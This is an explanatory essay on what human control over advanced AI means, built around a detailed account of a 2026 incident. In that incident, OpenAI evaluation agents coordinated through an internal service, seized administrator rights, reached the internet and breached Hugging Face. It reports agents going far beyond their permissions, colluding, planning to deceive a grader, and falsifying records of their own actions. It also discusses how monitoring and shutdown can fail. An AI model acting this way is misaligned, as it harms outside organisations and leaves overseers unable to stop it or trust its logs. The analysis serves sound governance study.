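# Human control over advanced AI: what it means and which institutions could secure it

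## Why human control over AI became a question for institutions

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Unlike older AI programs, which did one job such as recognising faces or filtering spam, these systems write, program and solve problems across many subjects. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading models.

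An agent is a model of this kind with tools attached, such as a web browser or a command line, that works towards a goal over many steps. A chatbot asked about a faulty program suggests a fix, which takes effect only if someone applies it. An agent given the same job opens the files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if it fails, usually without a person approving each step. This makes human control harder, because the agent may have acted before anyone checks what it is doing.

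Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the models. Deployers use them. A deployer can be a hospital, a bank or the developer itself, which often runs its newest models internally before outsiders see them. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but there are also outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities and behaviour of AI agents.

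In training, a model attempts very large numbers of tasks and receives a reward signal when it succeeds, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. In an evaluation, testers measure the model by giving it tasks, often inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. Neither stage involves customers, whereas until recently most public argument about AI risk concerned released products.

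### What "loss of control" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the risk of loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is difficult or impossible to regain. Both conditions must hold, so an agent that does something forbidden for an hour until an engineer switches it off does not meet the definition.

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and its role, according to the United Nations' *AI explained*, is scientific rather than regulatory. The panel released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July 2026. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they do not. According to UN News's summary of the findings, reliable methods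 for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The United Nations (2026) also noted that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

On the day the panel published, agents inside OpenAI had held administrator rights over one of the company's internal services for five days. OpenAI's security staff had looked into the activity on the second day and advised that the run did not need to stop.

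### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field, had no part in the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The tests ran in sandboxes, without the filters that OpenAI's products use to block dangerous hacking requests, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability.

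The events began earlier, during ordinary training, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, and tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May, another agent that was also missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own. The service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet.

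Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the runs continued. Engineers did not understand the wider significance of what they had seen in May until an audit in July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) attributes that detail to a thematic brief that the UN panel issued on 21 September.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the service as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The run continued until late on 4 July, when the volume of agent activity caused the service to fail. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found that agents had taken control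 of the service as administrators. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they had found. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board on the rebuilt service. The fullest account of the next five days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found the main board and exchanged over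 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, with its hacking filters off.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the automated grader they expected to check their work. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 across many attempts, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answers without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong route, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI had never put such a check in place, and the agents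 could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Agents found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet on 10 July and entered the company's systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of its infrastructure to having administrator-level access across several. By the end they had run code on 41 of its production workers (the processes that serve datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

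At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones that had been coordinating the rest. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew that an attack had taken place.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a concerned customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents were by then breaking into the company's own cloud systems. Responders investigating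 the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI halted the evaluation and told the public on 21 July.

Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work on that family of models was closed, but on 29 July OpenAI found one more version still running and stopped it.

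### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages between agents that drew each one further off course. It concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took the harsher view that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

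The word "rare" is hard to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's findings. Its researchers reviewed the training records and found that probing of forbidden infrastructure had increased during one of the runs that produced the research model, because the model had sometimes earned reward for it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the live systems of real organisations. UK AISI reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own security tests, 15 of them by a single Claude agent.

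OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which scans the reasoning text a model produces as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI reconstructed this itself, after it knew what to look for.

The outside researchers focused more on the agents' behaviour as a group. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent of similar ability could have reached. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions. The falsifications the researchers found were small tests aimed at the automated grader, not at human reviewers, but they are a problem for anyone who plans to supervise agents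 by reading their logs.

The investigation had narrow terms. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The researchers took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and they say its analysis was often unreliable. They did not examine the May events, the safeguards or OpenAI's response. The agents' behaviour has therefore had an independent check, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

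According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of its September brief, the UN panel called the incident an early warning of one way humans could lose control of AI. The panel concluded that its successful end offers no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. It added that safeguards designed today may fail once systems can understand them and plan around them.

None of these bodies claims that humanity lost control of an AI system in July 2026, and by the definition above it did not. People regained control within days, though they had to revoke credentials and rebuild servers. IST, writing before the full reports came out, placed the incident at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). That seems about right, though luck was part of the reason the incident was not worse. Most of the attackers stopped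 for reasons nobody has explained, and the victim was an AI company with its own AI-based defences, whereas a hospital might have noticed much later.

### Who could have stopped it, who was watching, and who answers for it

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at several points, at least before they began to take over its own systems. On 27 June responders saw the evaluation and judged that it could continue. On 5 July they took the compromised service down, but the tests were running again two days later. Nobody both understood what the signs meant and had the job of acting on them. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' terms, this was a gap in institutional rather than technical control. OpenAI's remedies also suggest that the gap was institutional. Staff who receive a severe alert may now end an experiment, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes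 that the alert is false. OpenAI has also promised to clarify who has the right to decide on a pause, which suggests that this was unclear before.

A team saw the traffic in May, and monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but the leaders in charge of incident response had only part of the information. The METR and Redwood researchers came by invitation on 29 July, after the incident had ended. OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

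On accountability, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general instructed it to preserve its records. OpenAI handled the investigation and its remedies through its own safety governance, which includes a committee of its foundation's board. In its account of 27 June, OpenAI attributes the advice to let the run continue to "the on-call response staff" but does not say who, if anyone, had the authority to overrule them.

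## What control is and what it requires

On 27 June OpenAI's responders could see unusual activity and could have ended the run, but they let it continue for another week. Whether OpenAI controlled its agents during that week depends on what control means. Here, control means the capacity to direct, limit or stop a system before or while it acts, in time to change the outcome. This definition draws on engineering, the study of companies and recent work on AI, which define control quite differently.

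### What engineers and management scholars mean by control

Control theory is the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. A controller measures what a system is doing, compares the reading with a target, adjusts an input to close the gap, and measures again. Engineers call this loop feedback. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He based his 1948 account of control on feedback, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026).

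Such a loop depends on two properties. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs. It is controllable if the available inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. Suppose a car on a straight road has one pedal that speeds it up or slows it down, and its state is its position and speed. The car is controllable, because the right sequence of accelerating and braking brings it to any position at any speed. It is not observable from the speedometer alone, which doesn't show where the car is. If two identical cars share the same pedal, the pair is not controllable. The driver cannot choose both final positions, because the gap between the cars depends only on their starting positions and speeds.

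Engineers can test exactly whether a simple system is controllable. They write the change in the state x as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is the input, A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on the state. If the state has n components, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that the input can push the state in n independent directions. For the single car, n is 2 because the state consists of position and speed. The pedal changes the speed directly and the position through the speed, so the car is controllable.

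According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), controllability requires a known system and sufficient feedback. The paper argues that if the context changes, or nobody has restricted what the system may do, it is impossible to design controls that limit its failures. Large language models are a poor fit for the requirement of a known system, because their developers know every number inside the model but cannot calculate from those numbers what an agent will do on a new task. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, is nevertheless an attempt to apply controllability to AI.

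In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, another founder of cybernetics, added that a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it meets. He called this the law of requisite variety. A heater, for example, cannot cool a room that gets too hot. Likewise, an on-call engineer who can only let ten thousand agents run or shut them all down can end an incident but not control how it unfolds.

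Management scholars need a definition of control that also fits people. Manheim and Homewood quote Herman's 1981 work, which defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". This definition requires no target or feedback loop. A board that can dismiss its chief executive has control in this sense, even if it could never bring the share price to a chosen level. Similarly, a developer with a reliable off switch has some control over a model it cannot steer. That is a good reason to count limiting and stopping a system as control, as well as directing it.

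Chin and colleagues define control much more broadly, as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, provided the outcome would not have happened anyway, as a sunrise would. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court. The definition is useful for thinking about society as a whole, but it seems too broad for judging who controls a particular system. A company with complete command of its agents would count as lacking control whenever it kept missing its sales targets.

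They also complain, with some justification, that most writing on loss of control never explains what control is. One of their examples is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which classes loss of control as a malfunction risk. The report's definition identifies an extreme outcome but doesn't help us tell how much control a developer has on an ordinary day.

### Technical and institutional control

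None of these definitions requires any particular person to hold the capacity. By contrast, Rosenbacke and colleagues require that identifiable people and institutions be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action while that can still alter the outcome. They also require those people to be accountable for failing to act. Accountability is better treated as separate from control, since an engineer can have a working off switch without being accountable to anyone.

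Technical control, in their terms, means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Suppose a data centre has a working cut-off switch, but only one vice-president may order its use and she is on a long flight. The company has technical control without institutional control. Suppose instead that she gives the order at once, but a copy of the model is already running on a stranger's servers. The company then lacks technical control because the switch cannot stop that copy. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem in late July, when a version of its research model was still running after the reported shutdown.

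Formal authority is not enough either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), people who review an AI system's actions are effective only if they have usable evidence, enough time to study it, and both the permission and the ability to change the result. Otherwise their approval is largely a formality. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders seem to have lacked an understanding of the evidence.

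### Direct and social control

A company can control an AI system and still harm the public with it. The economist Anton Korinek distinguishes direct control, where a system does what its operator wants, from social control, where it does what society wants. He makes the distinction in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, an article about the Facebook Files, the 2021 press reports based on whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures. Korinek treats direct control as a technical problem and social control as a governance problem, and he proposes a new public agency to work on both.

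Facebook's recommendation system chose posts by predicting which ones each user would engage with, and it did this very well. In that respect the company had direct control. According to Haugen, the company knew from internal research that Instagram use was associated with serious body-image problems among teenage girls and did not adequately address them. Social control was missing, and a system that followed the company's objective more effectively might have made things worse.

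Facebook also lost direct control. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines, but the platform instead became a source of rampant misinformation. The operator and the public wanted roughly the same thing, and neither got it. Korinek's other examples include an Amazon recruitment system that was biased against women and a Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting offensive tweets.

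Social control without direct control is less common. For example, a debt-collection firm might build a service on a rented model and instruct it to threaten customers with arrest. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, the firm cannot make its own product do what the firm wants, and the public is better off. The term "the operator" is also ambiguous in such cases, because one company trains the model and another deploys it.

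Technical and institutional control differ in the means they use, while direct and social control differ in whose aims they serve. A company may have reliable off switches and managers with full authority to use them, yet leave a harmful system running because it is profitable. But social control usually depends on direct control. A law requiring a company to prevent some harm achieves little if the company cannot make its system comply.

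Operators can also get exactly what they asked for and regret it. Korinek's example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly warns that people with technical control may still cause bad outcomes because they cannot foresee complex consequences. It suggests giving operators advanced forecasting tools. These might help, but if the forecasts come from AI, operators must trust a second system as well.

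### The time condition

In all of Korinek's corporate examples, people detected the failure only after it occurred. Control must come in time, and this requirement can be defined precisely.

Suppose a system begins a harmful course of action at time zero. Monitoring has to detect it, someone has to assess what the alert means, someone has to decide what to do, and the resulting action has to take effect. Each step waits for the one before, and the system keeps acting throughout. People therefore have control over that harm only if

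detection + assessment + decision + action < time until the harm is irreversible

In a hypothetical case, an agent with stolen credentials is deleting a company's records and will destroy the last backup within 10 minutes.

| Stage (minutes) | People decide first | Automatic hold |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 2 |
| Reading the evidence | 15 | after the hold |
| Decision | 5 | after the hold |
| Cut-off | 1 | 1 |
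| **Time until the system stops** | **23** | **3** |
| Time until harm is irreversible | 10 | 10 |

If people decide first, the system stops 13 minutes too late, even though every part has worked as designed. If the manager decided instantly, the total time would only fall to 18 minutes. To save the backup, staff would have to read the evidence and decide in under 7 minutes. An automatic hold, which pauses the system as soon as the alert arrives, restores control because staff can read the evidence and decide while the system is paused.

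A hold cannot make up for slow detection. If the alert takes 12 minutes, the backup is already gone, and only a restriction set beforehand, such as never giving the agent access to backups, could have saved it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that preventive restrictions can block actions without first detecting each dangerous one. Engineers rely on such restrictions where machines act too quickly for people to respond. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injector pumps, for which designers can set out the relevant conditions and limits in advance. Nobody can list all such conditions and limits for a general-purpose agent.

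OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, which would be too slow in this illustration. The alert takes 2 minutes and the cut-off takes 1, so the agent could run for 33 minutes. The same rule might have been fast enough at Hugging Face if a severe alert had come early in the attack, because the agents took most of 13 hours to gain their widest access. Engineers actually took two months to understand what they had first seen in May.

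Another way to satisfy the inequality is to limit the AI so that people have more time to respond. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, describes hardware controls that could do this. AI chips could enforce a speed limit. At a third of its normal speed, the agent in the illustration would need 30 minutes to destroy the backup, so a response of 23 minutes would succeed, provided the alert came no later than before. Chips could also run a model only for a small licensed amount of computing, after which it stops unless someone renews the licence. But a person who has to renew a licence every five minutes will soon do it out of habit or hand the job to a program.

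An automatic hold stops a system without anyone judging the case at hand. People choose the trigger in advance, without knowing the circumstances, and judge again only before restarting the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices cross a preset level so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A trading halt mostly delays transactions, but stopping an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders could injure someone, so staff or a simpler system would have to take over.

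The other drawback of an automatic hold is false alarms. If only one alert in a hundred is real and each hold lasts the 20 minutes that staff need to read and decide, a company loses 33 hours of work to false alarms for every real one. Engineers under pressure will then make the trigger less sensitive, which brings back the late alert. The automatic hold seems clearly right for a training run or a hacking test, where no customer is waiting and the lost hours seem acceptable. The decision is harder for systems that people depend on from minute to minute.

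The comparison also applies over months. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for when developers make consequential changes to a system faster than anyone can assess them and put adequate safeguards in place. Control lag does not always lead to failure, since existing restrictions may cover the change or the developer can postpone the release.

### Can people control a system more capable than themselves?

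Some researchers think that no arrangement of this kind could control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, and that nobody can show that a non-deterministic system will always be 100% safe. Manheim and Homewood cite his 2023 work with Mario Brcic for the view that control is fundamentally impossible.

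Much depends here on the words "permanently" and "100%". No airline or bank meets that standard, and nobody concludes that aircraft are uncontrollable. The standard makes more sense, though, when a single failure cannot be undone. Suppose, again as an illustration, that control over a system has a one in ten thousand chance of failing on any given day, independently of other days. The chance of at least one failure over ten years is then about 31%. A company could accept that risk if each failure meant an outage, but the risk would be far too high if the first failure were permanent.

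*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish. A perfect safety checker could determine, for any program, whether it will ever do harm. If we add to a harmless program a harmful instruction that runs once it finishes, the combined program does harm if and only if the original finishes. Checking the combined program would therefore show whether the original finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible in general, so no perfect checker can exist.

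The proof is sound, but it assumes that the checker must be right about every possible program. A practical checker can reject any program it fails to verify. A supervisor can also stop a program after ten minutes without knowing whether it would ever have finished. The result rules out perfect prediction, which control by interruption or strict approval does not need.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) treats control as a matter of power rather than prediction, using an economic model in which stronger agents can take resources from weaker ones. Someone who switches on an AI stronger than themselves eventually loses control of all their resources if, among other conditions, the AI's best outcome requires more resources than that person and all agents of equal or lesser strength hold combined. An off switch is the usual remedy, but a common objection is that the AI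 would disable it. The paper cites a model in which the AI may let the person keep control of the switch, because its interests match the person's and the person sometimes knows something the AI does not.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) precisely define a related property, shutdown instructability, and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to users. These results apply only to systems that have the property, so developers would still have to find out whether a trained model has it.

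Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of giving it to their makers. He counts people as in control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that this kind of control is essentially unattainable with superintelligence.

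Part of Aguirre's case is that control is adversarial, so people would be competing with a system faster and more strategic than they are. This assumes that the system's goals conflict with theirs. He points to deception and resistance to shutdown in existing models, which makes the assumption reasonable but does not prove it. Sienicki and Sienicki object that although a system may gain from resources or continued operation in some settings, it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

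His argument from speed applies even if AI is not hostile. He imagines a human chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does, so that a year of its business passes in about a week of her life. By the time she has read a report, it is long out of date, and she ends up approving summaries that others have written. He assumes that she must follow what the company is doing to control it. Critics could reply that shareholders control firms whose daily work they never see, and that she could hire auditors who work at the company's speed.

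For a superintelligent AI, those auditors would have to be other AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki support a modest form of this, in which automated checks and limited permissions keep activity within bounds that people can assess and direct people's attention to the decisions with the greatest impact. AI auditing works only if the auditors are competent and do not side with the systems they check. The July incident casts doubt on both conditions, since the outside investigators often found GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable at reading transcripts, and large numbers of agents meant to work separately cooperated. Good test results may not show that auditors meet these conditions, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

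*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building powerful AI that provably satisfies requirements people have specified, using advanced AI to help with the verification. Checking a mathematical proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program could check the work of a system far more capable than its users. The approach assumes that people can write down what they want, which Midas failed to do, and that the proof rests on an accurate model of the world.

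Critics doubt the second assumption in particular. A contributor to *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that finite hardware can never measure and model all of an AI's interactions with the outside world. That is true, but a controller needs only the variables that matter for the harm in question, just as a thermostat can work without modelling the whole house. Nobody knows how to list those variables for a general-purpose agent, however, and in late 2025 Manheim and Homewood still described reliable world models with provable claims as something researchers were working towards.

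Aguirre concedes that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and expanded gradually, might in theory give people control of superintelligence. He thinks the industry would have to reverse its current priorities almost completely for this to happen. He therefore disagrees with Tegmark and Omohundro more about whether developers will have the proofs before they have superintelligence than about what is possible.

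Limiting an AI's permissions can avoid the need to judge its motives. The essay *option control* explains that if an AI has no available option with a non-trivial chance of leading to a takeover, its motives no longer matter for preventing one. This has obvious merit for current systems. An agent that can only read a database cannot directly alter it, however clever it is, although people may still act on bad advice it gives them. The essay also notes that much of the debate assumes such restrictions are not realistically available for superintelligence. To impose them, designers must know every route open to the system, and OpenAI had overlooked one in its own software-package service. A useful system also needs permissions, and each new one may open another route.

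Even if one of these methods works, companies may not use it. In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, observes that AI-run companies could operate much faster than human-run ones, and that the same might apply to armies and governments. He considers all the proposals for keeping people in control flawed, including his own. Aguirre likewise argues that competition and the economic pressure to delegate undermine control in practice. This argument depends less on guesses about superintelligence than his others do. A company that drops a human approval step because its rivals have done so gives up control over ordinary agents, and it could restore the step with little disadvantage if its rivals had to do the same.

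## Meaningful human control and responsibility

A company gains nothing from keeping a human approval step if the person approving accepts whatever the system proposes. Campaigners against autonomous weapons raised this problem long before AI agents existed. Article 36 (2015), a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, told members of parliament that control must mean more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. It called this "meaningful human control", and philosophers have since tried to explain what makes control meaningful. They usually answer that control is meaningful when it leaves a person responsible for what the system does.

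### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 the British government promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Two years earlier, its Ministry of Defence had said that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation, if it properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. Both statements could be true only if "human control" meant as little as setting some parameters of a weapon's mission, which someone always does. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would be accountable for the outcome.

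As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that this left unclear what humans were supposed to control. It could be the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Promises of human control over AI are ambiguous in the same way. A company may mean control over a model, an agent's run or each of the agent's actions, and these require very different things.

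The campaigners also worried about blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because they may cause harm that nobody could foresee or prevent, and it seems unfair to blame anyone for it. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not predict it, the commander did not order it, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because the ethics of war require that someone be responsible for the deaths.

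Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, and a legislature could always name someone to take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reply that naming someone in this way suits compensation better than punishment. Some compensation rules require only that a person had a fairly simple causal influence on events. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and convicting a commander who lacked them would be unfair and hard to achieve in court. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore ask what kind of control would make someone genuinely responsible.

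### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Their answer starts with ordinary human action. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, even if earlier causes fully explain what they did. Guidance control requires a way of deciding that responds to reasons, so that the person would recognise strong reasons for or against acting and follow them in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help may not meet this condition, because she knows that she ought to go out but is unable to.

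The process must also be the person's own. Brainwashing removes responsibility because someone else has planted the motives. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen that method and is responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system rather like the coin, as one element of the process through which people decide and act. They then restate both parts for processes that involve machines and many people.

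Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. A system under meaningful human control must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks temperature because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been different. Similarly, if R is a reason or fact that calls for behaviour B, a system tracks R when

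- if R held, the system would do B, and
- if R did not hold, the system would not do B.

These conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. They require only sufficient responsiveness, because no real system is perfectly reliable, and how much is sufficient depends on the use.

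The reasons may belong to designers, programmers or legislators as well as the operator. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also makes this point when it describes control that reaches the system indirectly, through a chain of people. The reasons can also be bad ones. A commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over the attack and is culpable for it. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee what Korinek calls social control.

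Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which resembles how we judge drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. For an autonomous system, at least one person involved in its design or use must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

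The same person has to meet both requirements. A weapon's programmers might know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The two groups together meet both requirements, but there is still a responsibility gap because no one person does.

### Control with nobody at the switch

Neither condition mentions an operator. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that commanders could in principle plan so carefully that a weapon operates only where it will act on the commanders' reasons. But they doubt that commanders can do this yet, because a general would have to know, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate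 it at once and whether the enemy could take it over.

People can also control a system by arranging its surroundings. An automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may remain under meaningful control if the road authority gives such cars their own lanes.

Conversely, the person operating the machine may have no meaningful control over it. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on helps cause the result, but has no information on which to base a different decision. Others may control only a minor part of the process, or misunderstand what the machine can do.

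Decisions made in advance easily satisfy the time condition because they come before the harm begins, but the relevant reasons can change afterwards. A missile aimed at an empty depot no longer tracks the commander's reasons once a school bus parks beside the depot, unless the missile can detect the bus or someone can call it off. Removing the operator therefore makes it much more important that the system can detect such changes or be reliably recalled.

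### Whose reasons must the system track?

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the account to AI agents. In its main example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence, and it handles dozens of items an hour. The agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it disproportionately turns down her students, who tend to ask at short notice. It has tracked her proximal reasons, those close to each action, such as a full diary, but missed a distal reason, her broader commitment to supervising students, which is not apparent from any single refusal.

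She cannot review every message without losing the benefit of the agent. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" beforehand, setting out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should consider and when it must consult her. She then inspects the pattern of its actions and revises the agenda. Managers delegate to staff in a similar way, but an agent has not learned the workplace's unwritten norms, so she has to write down much more.

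In an argument that Baum and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp claims that systems must track normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, and not just motivating reasons, which move a person to act. Suppose a passenger tells her car to hurry because she believes her flight leaves at six, when it actually leaves at nine. Her belief is a motivating reason, but she has no normative reason to hurry. Theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's excuse addicts because addicts cannot respond to the real reasons for stopping, although they respond very well to their cravings.

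But normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. Utilitarians, for example, think that everyone has a reason to prevent suffering. On that view, the reason to avoid hitting a cyclist belongs equally to the driver, the car's designer and the transport minister. A car that brakes for cyclists tracks the reasons of all three, so we cannot use tracking to determine which of them is responsible if it fails to brake.

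Veluwenkamp's preferred repair is to use tracking only to describe how the system ought to behave, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible. Baum and colleagues instead tie reasons to roles. The group leader has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor as a supervisor, so these reasons are hers even if their ultimate basis is universal. Baum and colleagues accept that their account applies only where someone occupies such a role. Veluwenkamp's repair seems better for AI, since many systems serve people whose roles have little in common, but it makes responsibility depend entirely on tracing.

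### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Engineers cannot build directly to either condition. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) derives four properties that designers can work on. One of its test cases is a hiring program that scores recorded video interviews.

1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain and stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which automated driving works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which people ought, or ought not, to use the system.
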